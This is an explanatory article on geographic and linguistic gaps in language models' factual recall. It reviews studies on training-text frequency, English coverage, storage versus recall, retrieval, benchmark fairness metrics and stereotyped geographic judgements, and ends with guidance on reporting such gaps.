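More training text about a country should help a model learn facts it is missing, but may do little for facts it has learned but can't recall. These recall failures occur even when the question is in English.

### How often a topic appears in training text

The simplest explanation is that training text covers some places more than others. To measure how much a topic's frequency in training text affects recall, Smith, Shock and colleagues (*Predictable Confabulations*, 2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas. Software checked whether the references were real and accurate, and another model judged their relevance. Together these gave a score from 0 to 1. Few companies publish their training text, so the researchers estimated each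 topic's frequency from the number of works on it in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly publications.

They then fitted a formula to 16 of the models, which have between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets):

*quality* = *σ*(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the first term is 2.73. Climate change has about 1.22 million works, which adds 2.80. Subtracting 5.19 leaves 0.34, which *σ* converts to a score of 0.58. Rural school dropout has 32 works, which add only 0.69, so the total is −1.77 and the score is 0.15.

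The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Parameters | Climate change | Rural school dropout | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 1,600 billion | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.35 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and wasn't one of the 16 models, actually scored 0.90 and 0.43. According to the formula, a model must be about twice as large to do equally well on a topic ten times rarer.

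Smith and colleagues based the formula on an account of how networks store concepts. A model has to store more concepts than it has independent directions, so the concepts overlap and interfere with one another. The interference shrinks roughly as 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of directions available for facts and grows with the model's size. A concept's signal grows with its frequency in the training text, and the model recalls the concept when this signal is stronger than the interference. The results fit this account but don't rule out others.

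The formula explains about 60% of the variation in scores, with model size accounting for 42 percentage points and topic frequency for 18. Rare topics were also harder because there were fewer works to choose from, which is unrelated to training. To do well on rural school dropout, a model had to name ten of perhaps 32 works, while on climate change it could choose the ten it recalled best from more than a million. All the topics were in English, and none was a country.

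In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-7B, whose public training text let them count how often facts appear. For 1,197 facts in 12 languages, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the object, such as France and Paris. The probability of a correct answer rose with the logarithm of this count, with a correlation of 0.93. The count was a less reliable predictor for individual facts. Even with the best cut-off for each language, a rule that predicted a correct answer above the cut-off and a wrong one below it was right for 60% of facts in Spanish and 84% in Greek.

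Such correlations can't prove that the text caused the recall, since well-known subjects may be easier for other reasons. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing text. The researchers continued training a small English model on Persian web pages and tested it in Persian on 500 facts, with five answer options each. Accuracy rose from 26.0% before the Persian training to 46.6% after it. When they removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subjects of the facts, accuracy reached only 32.4%. When they instead removed a similar amount of other text, accuracy was 47.2%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore depended on sentences about the subjects.

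### Whether a topic has reached English

Most models train mainly on English, so a Japanese or Georgian topic may need to appear in English text before they learn much about it. In *WikiOriginQA*, Haneda, Kishinami and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this by using article creation dates in 342 Wikipedia editions to find which language covered each topic first. The hot spring resort Kusatsu Onsen, for example, presumably had a Japanese article first.

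They chose eight languages, each an official language of only one country, and sampled 1,000 topics for each. GPT-5 wrote a question from each article, with the article's title as the answer, and translated it into English. A strict quality filter then removed most of the questions. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, and these are its scores:

| Language of the first article | Questions | With an English article | Correct |
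|---|---|---|---|
| English | 120 | 120 | 65.0% |
| Afrikaans | 81 | 24 | 40.7% |
| Estonian | 43 | 10 | 37.2% |
| Pashto | 26 | 3 | 34.6% |
| Slovak | 45 | 14 | 28.9% |
| Japanese | 108 | 19 | 26.9% |
| Catalan | 98 | 16 | 22.4% |
| Ukrainian | 41 | 3 | 19.5% |
| Georgian | 61 | 8 | 11.5% |

GPT-5 was more accurate on topics that had an English article. It answered about 52% of questions on these topics correctly for Japanese and 54% for Afrikaans. For topics without one, the figures work out to about 21% and 35%. But only 19 of the Japanese questions were on topics with an English article, and the 95% Wilson interval for that score is about 32% to 73%.

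Haneda and colleagues conclude that coverage in English affects what models learn, but they acknowledge that topics with an English article may be easier anyway. Such topics are probably better known and have more written about them in Japanese too.

The scoring may also favour topics with an English article. A reply had to match an accepted name exactly, and the English article's title counted as one of those names. Without such an article, the list could contain an odd translation. When GPT-5 called a Japanese river "Furo River", the program marked it wrong because the expected English name was "Ageless River". A manual check found that 14 of the 79 Japanese answers marked wrong were correct, which would raise GPT-5's score from 27% to 40%. Mismatched English names can't explain the whole pattern, because GPT-5 also did better on topics with an English article when it answered in Japanese,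 scoring 68% on them and 37% overall.

The Persian experiment gives clearer evidence about English text. Of the 500 facts, 114 concerned subjects from the Persian-speaking world, such as historical figures. These subjects were about as common in the Persian text as globally famous subjects, but about 690 times rarer in the English text. With the Persian sentences about them removed, the model got 21.1% of these facts right when asked in English, barely better than chance, compared with 60.6% of the facts about globally famous subjects. The model had learned almost nothing from English about the subjects from the Persian-speaking world that it could use in Persian.

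Oji and colleagues also report that, of the facts the model got right in English, it got 41.5% right in Persian for globally famous subjects and 25.0% for Persian ones. The second figure is based on about 24 facts, some of which the model probably guessed, so it is weak evidence. Even for subjects mentioned between 1 million and 10 million times in English, the rate was only 51%, compared with 82% when the Persian sentences were left in. English coverage only partly made up for the missing Persian text.

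### National wealth

In *TiEBe*, the test of news events in 22 countries, accuracy rose with the size of a country's economy. The table shows Spearman correlations for events before 2023. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| National indicator | Questions in English | Questions in the national language |
|---|---|---|
| Gross domestic product (GDP) | 0.73 | 0.77 |
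| Human Development Index | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Average years of schooling | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Population | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Models probably recall more about richer countries because those countries have more newspapers, websites and Wikipedia editors, which produce more text about them for training. Larger countries producing more news can't be the whole explanation, because population hardly matters. The correlations are higher in national languages partly because the models handled Amharic and Tok Pisin badly, which lowered recall for Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea on top of the effect of any missing knowledge.

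These figures are imprecise because they cover only 22 countries. A rough 95% interval for the correlation with GDP in English runs from 0.4 to 0.9, which is too wide to show that income matters more than schooling. The three factors are also closely related.

The correlation between a country's wealth and models' accuracy doesn't show how wealth would affect recall. The events came from Wikipedia's yearly lists, which had 3,843 entries for the United States and 65 for Papua New Guinea. The events may therefore differ between countries in how widely the press reported them or how clearly the sources described them. To test whether differences in coverage explain the correlation, researchers would have to count mentions of each event in a model's training text and check whether wealth still predicted accuracy among events with similar counts.

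### Facts a model has learned but can't recall

A model may have learned a fact and still answer a question about it wrongly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tests storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, the researchers give the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, then either have it continue the text or add a question at the end. A fact counts as stored if the model is right more than half the time on either task. To test recall, they ask four questions without the passage, two in each direction, such as where the band Oasis played its first show and which famous band played its first show at the Boardwalk club. The model must get all four right to count as knowing the fact.

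GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without extended reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Storage requires only one success while recall requires four, so the recall problem looks larger than it would under equal standards.

The comparison between popular and rare facts is more convincing because it applies the same standards to both. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored and 63.3% of the rare ones it had stored.

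This could explain part of the gap between countries, since facts about poorly covered countries are often rare in training text. But the study doesn't compare countries, and a fact with a Wikipedia page is better documented than most. A model may never have stored the figures from a Nigerian health survey, for example. Researchers could check by giving it the survey's text up to each figure and seeing whether it produces the number.

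### How a fact passes from one language to another

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, traced how Llama-3.2-3B, a small model trained mostly on English, answers questions in other languages. A model processes text through a series of layers, each of which passes its result to the next. The researchers converted the intermediate results into words to see which answer the model favoured at each layer. For a Japanese prompt about Thailand's main religion, the usual steps would be:

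1. The early layers process the Japanese words.
2. Around layer 16, the English word for the relation, "religion", becomes the leading candidate.
3. By about layer 21, the English answer, "Buddhism", replaces it.
4. The last few layers convert "Buddhism" into the Japanese word.

The model answered correctly 21.3% of the time. In 21.7% of the errors, it reached the correct answer in English but failed to convert it into the language of the prompt. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer never became the leading candidate. The model may not have learned those facts, or the non-English prompt may have failed to trigger their recall. At layer 16, the relation was the leading candidate for 43.3% of English prompts but 32.7% of non-English ones, so at least some of the failures probably came from the prompt.

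The model got 56.1% of the answers right when asked only to translate them from English, so it could translate many words that it failed to convert when recalling a fact. Lu and colleagues calculated the average difference between the model's internal activity when translating and when recalling facts, and added that difference during recall. This raised the share of correct English answers that the model converted properly from 39.6% to 67.7%. A second adjustment strengthened the earlier recall steps. Together, the two adjustments raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average and by up to 37.6 in the weakest language. Neither adjustment added any facts, so the model must already have stored many of the facts it had failed to recall.

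This route through English may matter less for larger models and for local facts. The strongest models in INCLUDE-2.0 answered questions about local facts better in the original language than in English, which would be surprising if they recalled everything through English.

### Matching remedies to causes

| Remedy | Facts it should help with | Facts it can't help with |
|---|---|---|
| More training text about a region | Those the model never learned | Those already learned but not recalled |
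| More training text in a local language | Those the model recalls only in another language | Those missing from both the new text and earlier training |
| A larger model | Those that are rare in the training text | Those absent from the training text |
| Reasoning before answering | Those learned but hard to recall | Those never learned |
| Looking the answer up | Missing or recent facts that someone has published | Those with no source the system can find |

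Adding regional text is the most direct way to teach a model a missing fact, but the text has to contain that fact. In the Persian experiment, the researchers also replaced the removed sentences with neutral ones that named the subjects but gave no information about them. Accuracy fell to 28.0%, below the 32.4% the model reached with no sentences about the subjects at all. Publishing more pages that only mention Nigerian towns would therefore be a poor way to teach a model about Nigeria.

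The amount of text needed may also be large. Under the formula fitted by Smith and colleagues, a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 220,000 works on a topic, not 32, to reach a score of 0.5. The formula comes from a correlation, so it gives only a rough idea of what adding text would achieve.

A fairly small amount of further training in a local language can improve a model's command of it. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) started with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion English tokens. It scored 17.4 on a set of 14 Portuguese tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score. Another trillion English tokens raised this to 20.9, while 120 billion Portuguese tokens raised it to 27.1.

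This is good evidence that a language effect can be reduced, but the tasks don't test whether the model recalled more about Brazil. They include judging film reviews and finding answers in a supplied passage, and half are translations. Models adapted to Nigerian languages scored low on Nigerian statistics, which shows why language effects and recall of facts about a country need separate tests.

Larger models store more facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. But as the models grew, a larger share of their remaining errors came from facts they had stored but couldn't recall. Size can also widen a gap before narrowing it, because common topics improve first, as the predicted scores for climate change and rural school dropout show. Smith and colleagues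 estimate that a score of 0.90 on rural school dropout would require about 50 trillion parameters. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, which is still some 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Extended reasoning helps models recall facts they have stored. Models designed for it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly, but no more than about a fifth of those they hadn't stored. For Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning reduced the difference in recall between popular and rare facts from 21.4 to 12.5 points. Reasoning also requires more computation for every answer.

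A model can also reach stored facts by exploring a question in several languages. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that this improved results on *ECLeKTic* (2025), a test based on Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. The method also helped with facts about subjects that have articles in every language tested, so a model may need to explore other languages even when it has probably seen the subject in the language of the question.

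### Looking the answer up

Retrieval, in which a model consults a source before answering, avoids the need for recall. Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, tested it on 600 news statements, 100 from each of six regions, half of them true. The models labelled each statement "true", "false" or "unclear", first without looking anything up, then as agents that could open Wikipedia pages, and finally with the relevant article supplied. The study groups North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific as the Global North, and Africa, Latin America and the Middle East as the Global South.

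| Model | No lookup, North / South | Wikipedia agent, North / South | Article supplied, North / South |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.7% / 55.3% | 42.3% / 23.3% | 99.7% / 97.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0% / 77.7% | 63.0% / 34.0% | 99.0% / 98.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% / 75.3% | 88.3% / 72.0% | 99.7% / 98.3% |

Supplying each statement's source article reduced the gap to 2 points or less. This is close to the most that supplying text can narrow the gap, because the statement came directly from that article, and for false statements the article was the published fact-check.

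Coelho and colleagues conclude that access to Wikipedia widened the gap. The gap doubled for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from about 14 to 29 points, grew slightly for Llama, and hardly changed for GPT-4o. Accuracy fell mainly because the models gave more "unclear" verdicts, which counted as wrong. GPT-4o gave 184 of these without lookup and 396 with Wikipedia. Among the statements it labelled true or false, its accuracy rose from 94% to 97%, while Claude's stayed at 92% and Llama's at about 83%.

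The models' hesitation may have been appropriate if Wikipedia had nothing on a local news story. The agent could only fetch pages by name, and the models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to current chatbots that search the whole web. In WorldBench, web search removed most of the gap between rich and poor countries for one model, but World Bank figures are easy to find online in English.

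Many local facts have no English source, so a system may also have to use documents in another language. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this in *Where's Waldo?*, using recent facts that appeared in a French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia article but not in the English one. They gave eight models both articles and asked about each fact in English and in the other language. Five of the models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did about equally well in both languages. The other three, all small open models, did 12 to 18 points worse in English, even though one of the articles contained the answer.

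When the researchers altered the English article to contradict the one in the other language, the models tended to follow the article in the language of the question. Two people asking the same question, one in English and one in Korean, could therefore get different answers from the same two articles. Further training reduced the models' preference for the question's language by up to 61.5%.

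## What a recall gap means for fairness

A recall gap can be unfair in several ways. The test may favour some models over others, the model may give worse information about some places, or it may serve some of its users worse. Evidence of one kind of unfairness doesn't establish the others, and the remedies differ.

### Fairness to the models

The choice of facts in a benchmark can change how far one model appears to be ahead of another. On mLAMA, the English model BERT-base scored 37.9% and the Arabic model arBERT 24.4%, a lead of 13.5 points. On the Arab-West facts in DLAMA-v1, BERT-base scored 29.6% and arBERT 27.7%, a lead of 1.9 points. Keleg and Magdy point out that a biased benchmark gives high scores both to good models and to models that share its bias.

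BERT-base's lead over the local model also shrank in the other two pairs. The table gives its lead in percentage points, calculated from the published scores:

| Local model | mLAMA | DLAMA-v1, all facts | DLAMA-v1, non-Western facts | DLAMA-v1, Western facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arBERT (Arabic) | 13.5 | 1.9 | −6.1 | 8.3 |
| KyKim (Korean) | 25.6 | 14.3 | 16.2 | 12.4 |
| BETO (Spanish) | 14.4 | 7.8 | 10.9 | 4.8 |

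A better balance of regions can't explain the whole change. Even on DLAMA-v1's Western facts alone, BERT-base led arBERT by 8.3 points, well short of 13.5. BERT-base led KyKim and BETO by more on non-Western facts than on Western ones, so a larger share of non-Western facts would have widened those leads.

The two benchmarks differ in other ways that probably matter. mLAMA inherits LAMA's single-token answers, which suit an English BERT model regardless of the country a fact is about. Unlike mLAMA, DLAMA-v1 accepts several answers per fact, including broader ones. By Keleg and Magdy's figures, BERT-base's lead over arBERT would have been about 4.9 points without the broader answers. DLAMA-v1 also has fewer predicates and different lists of candidate answers. In both benchmarks, arBERT answered in Arabic and BERT-base in English, so the two models' scores differ in language as well as model.

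The total also depends on how many facts come from each region. Arab facts make up 45% of the Arab-West pair. If they made up about 58% and the scores for each region stayed the same, the two models would tie. No proportion is correct for every purpose, so someone choosing a model for a newspaper in Cairo should look at the Arab and Western scores separately. arBERT was better on the Arab facts, but a reader couldn't tell that from the totals.

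### Fairness to places and to users

Users may ask about countries other than their own, so a recall gap about a country doesn't affect only the people who live there. If a model recalls less about Algeria than about France, everyone who asks about Algeria gets worse answers, wherever they live. A user in Paris who asks about Algiers may even be easier to mislead than someone who lives there and is more likely to notice a mistake about the city. Algerians can also be harmed without using the model, for example if a foreign investor relies on a wrong figure about their country.

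A small example shows how the two kinds of gap are related. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about France correctly and 60% of questions about Algeria, whoever asks. Users in Paris ask about France 80% of the time and about Algeria 20% of the time. Users in Algiers ask about France 30% of the time and about Algeria 70% of the time. Their accuracies are:

Paris: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

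Algiers: 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%

The 30-point gap between the countries becomes a 15-point gap between the users. If both groups asked the same mix of questions, the gap between users would disappear, although the model would still recall less about Algeria.

Researchers judge such differences by several standards. *Equal accuracy across groups* requires accuracy to be the same for every group, or to differ by less than a stated limit. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy of the lowest-scoring group, here 60% for countries and 69% for users. A *quality-of-service harm* occurs when a product works less well for some groups of people than for others, even if nobody is denied access. This standard concerns users, so the figures to compare are 84% and 69%.

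The standards can disagree about which model is fairer. Suppose the developer could replace the current model with either of two others:

| Model | France | Algeria | Users in Paris | Users in Algiers | Gap between users (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 90% | 60% | 84% | 69% | 15 |
| Levelled down | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Improved | 96% | 64% | 89.6% | 73.6% | 16 |

If we judged fairness by equal accuracy, we would choose the levelled-down model, even though it is worse for both groups of users. Judging by worst-group accuracy would lead us to the improved model, which is better for both but leaves users in Algiers slightly further behind those in Paris. The increase in this gap looks larger if we count errors instead of correct answers. Users in Algiers currently get 1.9 times as many wrong answers as users in Paris, and with the improved model they would get 2.5 times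 as many.

The example leaves out the effect of language. If users in Algiers asked in Arabic and the current model lost a tenth of its correct answers as a result, its accuracy for them would fall from 69% to about 62%.

Chance alone can also produce some difference between groups, especially when there are many groups. Moayeri and colleagues measured the gap between the best and worst of seven world regions. To allow for chance, they also sorted the countries into seven random groups, repeated this ten times, and averaged the gaps. For nearly all 20 models, the gap between real regions was far larger than this average.

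Tests of fairness to users can miss differences that come from what people ask about. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* compared answers to the same prompt under different user names, and found no difference in overall quality between names that suggest different genders, races or ethnicities. ChatGPT could pass such a test and still give users in Algiers less accurate answers on average, because they ask more often about Algeria, where its recall is weaker.

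### Whether recall should be equal

The main argument for equal recall is that people rely on a model's answers without knowing where it is weak. Moayeri and colleagues expect people to ask factual questions despite developers' warnings about errors, and they think accuracy shouldn't differ substantially with a country's location or wealth. Their results also suggest that the replies give users little warning of mistakes. In 650 replies that mentioned the World Bank, the mean relative error was 0.465 when measured against the World Bank's own figures. Replies with apparent citations were no more accurate than those without.

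A model with unequal recall can still give reliable answers if it declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions about Algeria correctly and 10% incorrectly, and declines to answer the other 30%. About 86% of the answers it gives are correct, close to the 90% for France, even though it recalls much less about Algeria. This would protect users from many errors, but it wouldn't help someone who needed one of the missing answers.

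Developers would also need a dependable way to detect likely mistakes. Moayeri and colleagues tested one possible sign, variation in a model's answers, by asking each question five times. The correlation between variation and error across countries was 0.75 for population and 0.65 for access to electricity, but below 0.4 for the other nine statistics, so variation is a poor warning of error for most of these facts.

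Another argument for equal recall is that errors may add to existing inequalities in information. Readers can check a doubtful claim about France in many sources but may find few about Chad, so mistakes about Chad are harder to correct. *The silicon gaze* (Kerche, Zook and Graham, 2026) argues that language models inherit centuries of uneven record-keeping and could spread its effects into decisions about travel, hiring and investment. This is plausible, but the study examined ChatGPT's answers, not what people did after reading them. It is still unclear how much harm the answers cause.

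Facts differ in difficulty and in how many people want them. Far more people probably ask about Paris than about a small town in Chad, so improving answers about Paris may help more users. But current demand is an imperfect guide to need, because people in Chad have less reason to ask a chatbot about their country if its answers are poor. Difficulty also results partly from the imbalance in what people write about. A model may struggle to recall facts about a Chadian politician mainly because people have written so little about her. Comparing only equally well-documented facts would therefore leave out much of the gap that users in Chad experience.

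Developers can also reach equal recall by lowering the best scores. They are unlikely to do this deliberately, but a model can have a small gap because it performs poorly everywhere, as mBERT did in Arabic. A target based on worst-group accuracy doesn't reward this, especially if developers also require that no group's accuracy fall. It works less well with many small groups, because the lowest score may come from a country with very few questions or badly translated ones.

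Looking up an answer may matter more than recalling it, since web search nearly closed one model's gap between richer and poorer countries in WorldBench. But search takes time and can't supply unpublished facts. Developers need to test the product as people use it, with search if users have it, and also test recall separately to learn what happens when search fails.

Equal recall is more useful as a way to detect problems than as a target. A better target is to raise accuracy for the countries with the lowest scores without lowering it elsewhere, and to have models answer "I don't know" when they lack the fact. This would help people even if some difference between countries remained.

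### Travel advice and stories

Tests of recall count wrong answers, but a model can also give less useful or more stereotyped answers without stating anything false. Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi (2024), in *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, studied this in more than 300,000 responses from five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. About 100,000 were travel recommendations and 200,000 were stories. The researchers sampled up to 25 cities, towns and villages from each of 190 countries and put each name into simple prompts, such as a request for a story about a family from that place.

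The uniqueness score measures how rare the words in responses about one place are in responses about other places. A word like "dosa", which appears mainly in responses about India, raises the score. Travel recommendations for sub-Saharan Africa scored 37% to 43% lower than those for North America, depending on the model. Stories set in North America also named about twice as many places.

The tone of the stories differed too. The researchers used GPT-4 to label emotions, and it labeled 47% of the stories about sub-Saharan Africa as containing hardship, compared with 20% of those about North America. About 99% of all the stories also contained some joy. Among stories written by GPT-4, the share with hardship tended to be higher for poorer countries (its correlation with GDP per person was −0.54). The larger Llama and Mistral models showed about the same relationship with wealth as the smaller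 ones.

These results don't show that the travel advice was less accurate. Bhagat and colleagues tried to check whether the places named were near the destination, but found this too difficult, partly because a name like "the Himalayas" covers a large area. A response could therefore get a high uniqueness score by naming an attraction that doesn't exist. The score may also favour North America. Sub-Saharan Africa has nearly 50 countries, and a word that suits many of them will be less rare than one that suits only the United States or Canada.

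The hardship figures can also be read in different ways. Many people in poor countries do face hardship, and a model that never mentioned it would be misleading. But the prompts didn't ask for hardship, and a writer in Nairobi who wants a story about a school trip may not want poverty in it. The results show a difference in what models emphasise, which a test of birthplaces or capitals can't measure.

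### Rankings of places

Knowing facts about a place doesn't prevent a model from making prejudiced judgements about its people. Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, gave models the coordinates, address and surroundings of places around the world and asked for ratings from 0.0 to 9.9. The best ratings had a rank correlation with the real figures of 0.84 for population density and 0.89 for average temperature. The models could therefore rank places roughly correctly, although this doesn't mean they could recall exact figures.

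When asked to rate people's attractiveness, morality or intelligence, the same kind of models tended to give lower ratings to poorer places. The correlation with infant survival, which the researchers used as a measure of living conditions, was as high as 0.70. They combined several aspects of this bias in one score:

*B* = *ρ* × *MAD* × *a*²

Here *ρ* is the rank correlation between the ratings and living conditions, *MAD* is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and *a* is the share of requests the model answers. A correlation of 0.6 and an average distance of 1.5 give a score of 0.9 if the model always answers. If it answers half the time, the score falls to 0.225. A model that gives every place the same rating scores 0. Refusing to answer therefore improves a model's bias score but lowers its score on a recall test. Manvi and colleagues found much less bias in GPT-4 Turbo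 than in Gemini Pro.

Kerche and colleagues studied such judgements on a larger scale, sending 20.3 million queries to GPT-4o-mini between March and May 2025. A typical query was "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?", with an added instruction to name only one place and not to decline. The queries covered 311 comparisons, some with measurable answers and some without, such as which country has "better vibes".

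For each comparison between countries, the study asked the model about every pair of the 197 countries twice, with the order reversed the second time, for a total of 38,612 queries. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times, lost a point if the model chose the other country both times, and otherwise scored 0. About 16% of the comparisons ended in ties or refusals, most often on insulting questions such as which people are uglier or more stupid.

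When asked where people are smarter, the model ranked all high-income countries near the top and most African countries near the bottom, with Chad last. When asked where people are more beautiful within London, New York and Rio de Janeiro, it tended to choose neighbourhoods with more white or wealthy residents. National accuracy scores can't show differences between neighbourhoods.

The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) summarises the findings as a systematic preference for wealthier, Western regions. This fits the intelligence rankings, but the cultural rankings varied more. Iran came first for poetry and Costa Rica for "vibes", while Nigeria and Brazil ranked high for music. Kerche and colleagues suggest that a few famous associations, such as Persian poetry, can raise a country's ranking even when English text contains little else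 about its culture.

Their explanations are less certain than the rankings, and they acknowledge that their account of the causes is interpretive. They attribute sub-Saharan Africa's low ranking for bread partly to a lack of English text about local breads such as *kisra*, but they didn't measure the amount of text. They chose GPT-4o-mini after finding that its answers differed from those of the larger GPT-4o by only 3%, but they tested this on a single comparison of which places are friendlier to LGBTQ+ people.

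A ChatGPT spokesperson told Axios (*Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries*, 2026) that forced choices and older models don't reflect typical use or the behaviour of current models. The objection is reasonable, though the pattern persisted in one case without a forced choice. When Kerche and colleagues asked ChatGPT an open question about the best country in the world, it gave a long answer with several ways to judge, but the countries it named were all high-income and mostly Western. The spokesperson's statement included no results for newer models. The rankings are good evidence of the associations in one model from 2025, but they are little help in estimating how often people encounter such judgements in ordinary use.

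Questions like "Where are people smarter?" have no correct answer that a recall test could score. A model could recall facts about Chad and France equally well and still rank Chad last when asked that question. Developers therefore need separate tests for knowledge, usefulness and prejudice.

### What developers publish

Developers commonly describe a new model's tests in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes multilingual and factual tests but doesn't give accuracy by country in either set of results, and its table of contents lists no such breakdown.

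Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on Global MMLU, a set of exam questions in 42 languages, and 93.0% on MILU, which covers ten Indian languages and English. These averages could hide a low score in one language. A model that scored 95.5% in 41 languages and 32.5% in the other would still average 94.0% over all 42. Anthropic acknowledges that output quality varies by language. Even separate scores for each language wouldn't show how much the model knows about each country.

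Anthropic tested factual recall with AA-Omniscience, which covers 41 topics and doesn't allow the model to look anything up. The score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, and declining to answer doesn't affect it. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than the earlier Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more wrong answers. Reporting correct, wrong and declined answers separately shows this change, and the same method would work well for results by country.

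One system card can't show what all developers do. But cost is unlikely to seriously hinder publishing results by country, since WorldBench covers almost every country with only 2,225 short questions per model. Kerche and colleagues want regulators to require developers to report performance, refusals and sources by geography, and to protect researchers who test models independently. They also warn that companies could improve the published scores without changing much else. Varying the questions and letting outside researchers choose some of them would reduce this risk.

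### What a fair report of a gap should contain

- **Who or what the comparison is about.** A gap between facts about Algeria and France is evidence about places. To claim that users in Algeria get worse answers, researchers also need to know what those users ask and in which languages.
- **The score for each group, with the number of questions and a confidence interval.** The gap alone can't distinguish 90% and 60% from 40% and 10%. Researchers should also identify the lowest-scoring group and say whether any group lost accuracy compared with the previous model.
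- **Correct answers, wrong answers and refusals.** A model that often admits it doesn't know needs a different remedy from one that invents answers.
- **How the researchers chose and scored the facts.** This includes the share from each region, whether several answers were acceptable, and the constant-guess baseline. If two benchmarks differ in these respects, researchers shouldn't attribute the whole change in a gap to better regional balance.
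- **The exact model, the date and whether it could search.** Results with and without search answer different questions, and an older model's gap may not apply to its successor.
- **The limits of the claim.** Equal accuracy on capitals and birthplaces doesn't establish that a model gives equally useful travel advice or avoids insulting judgements about people.
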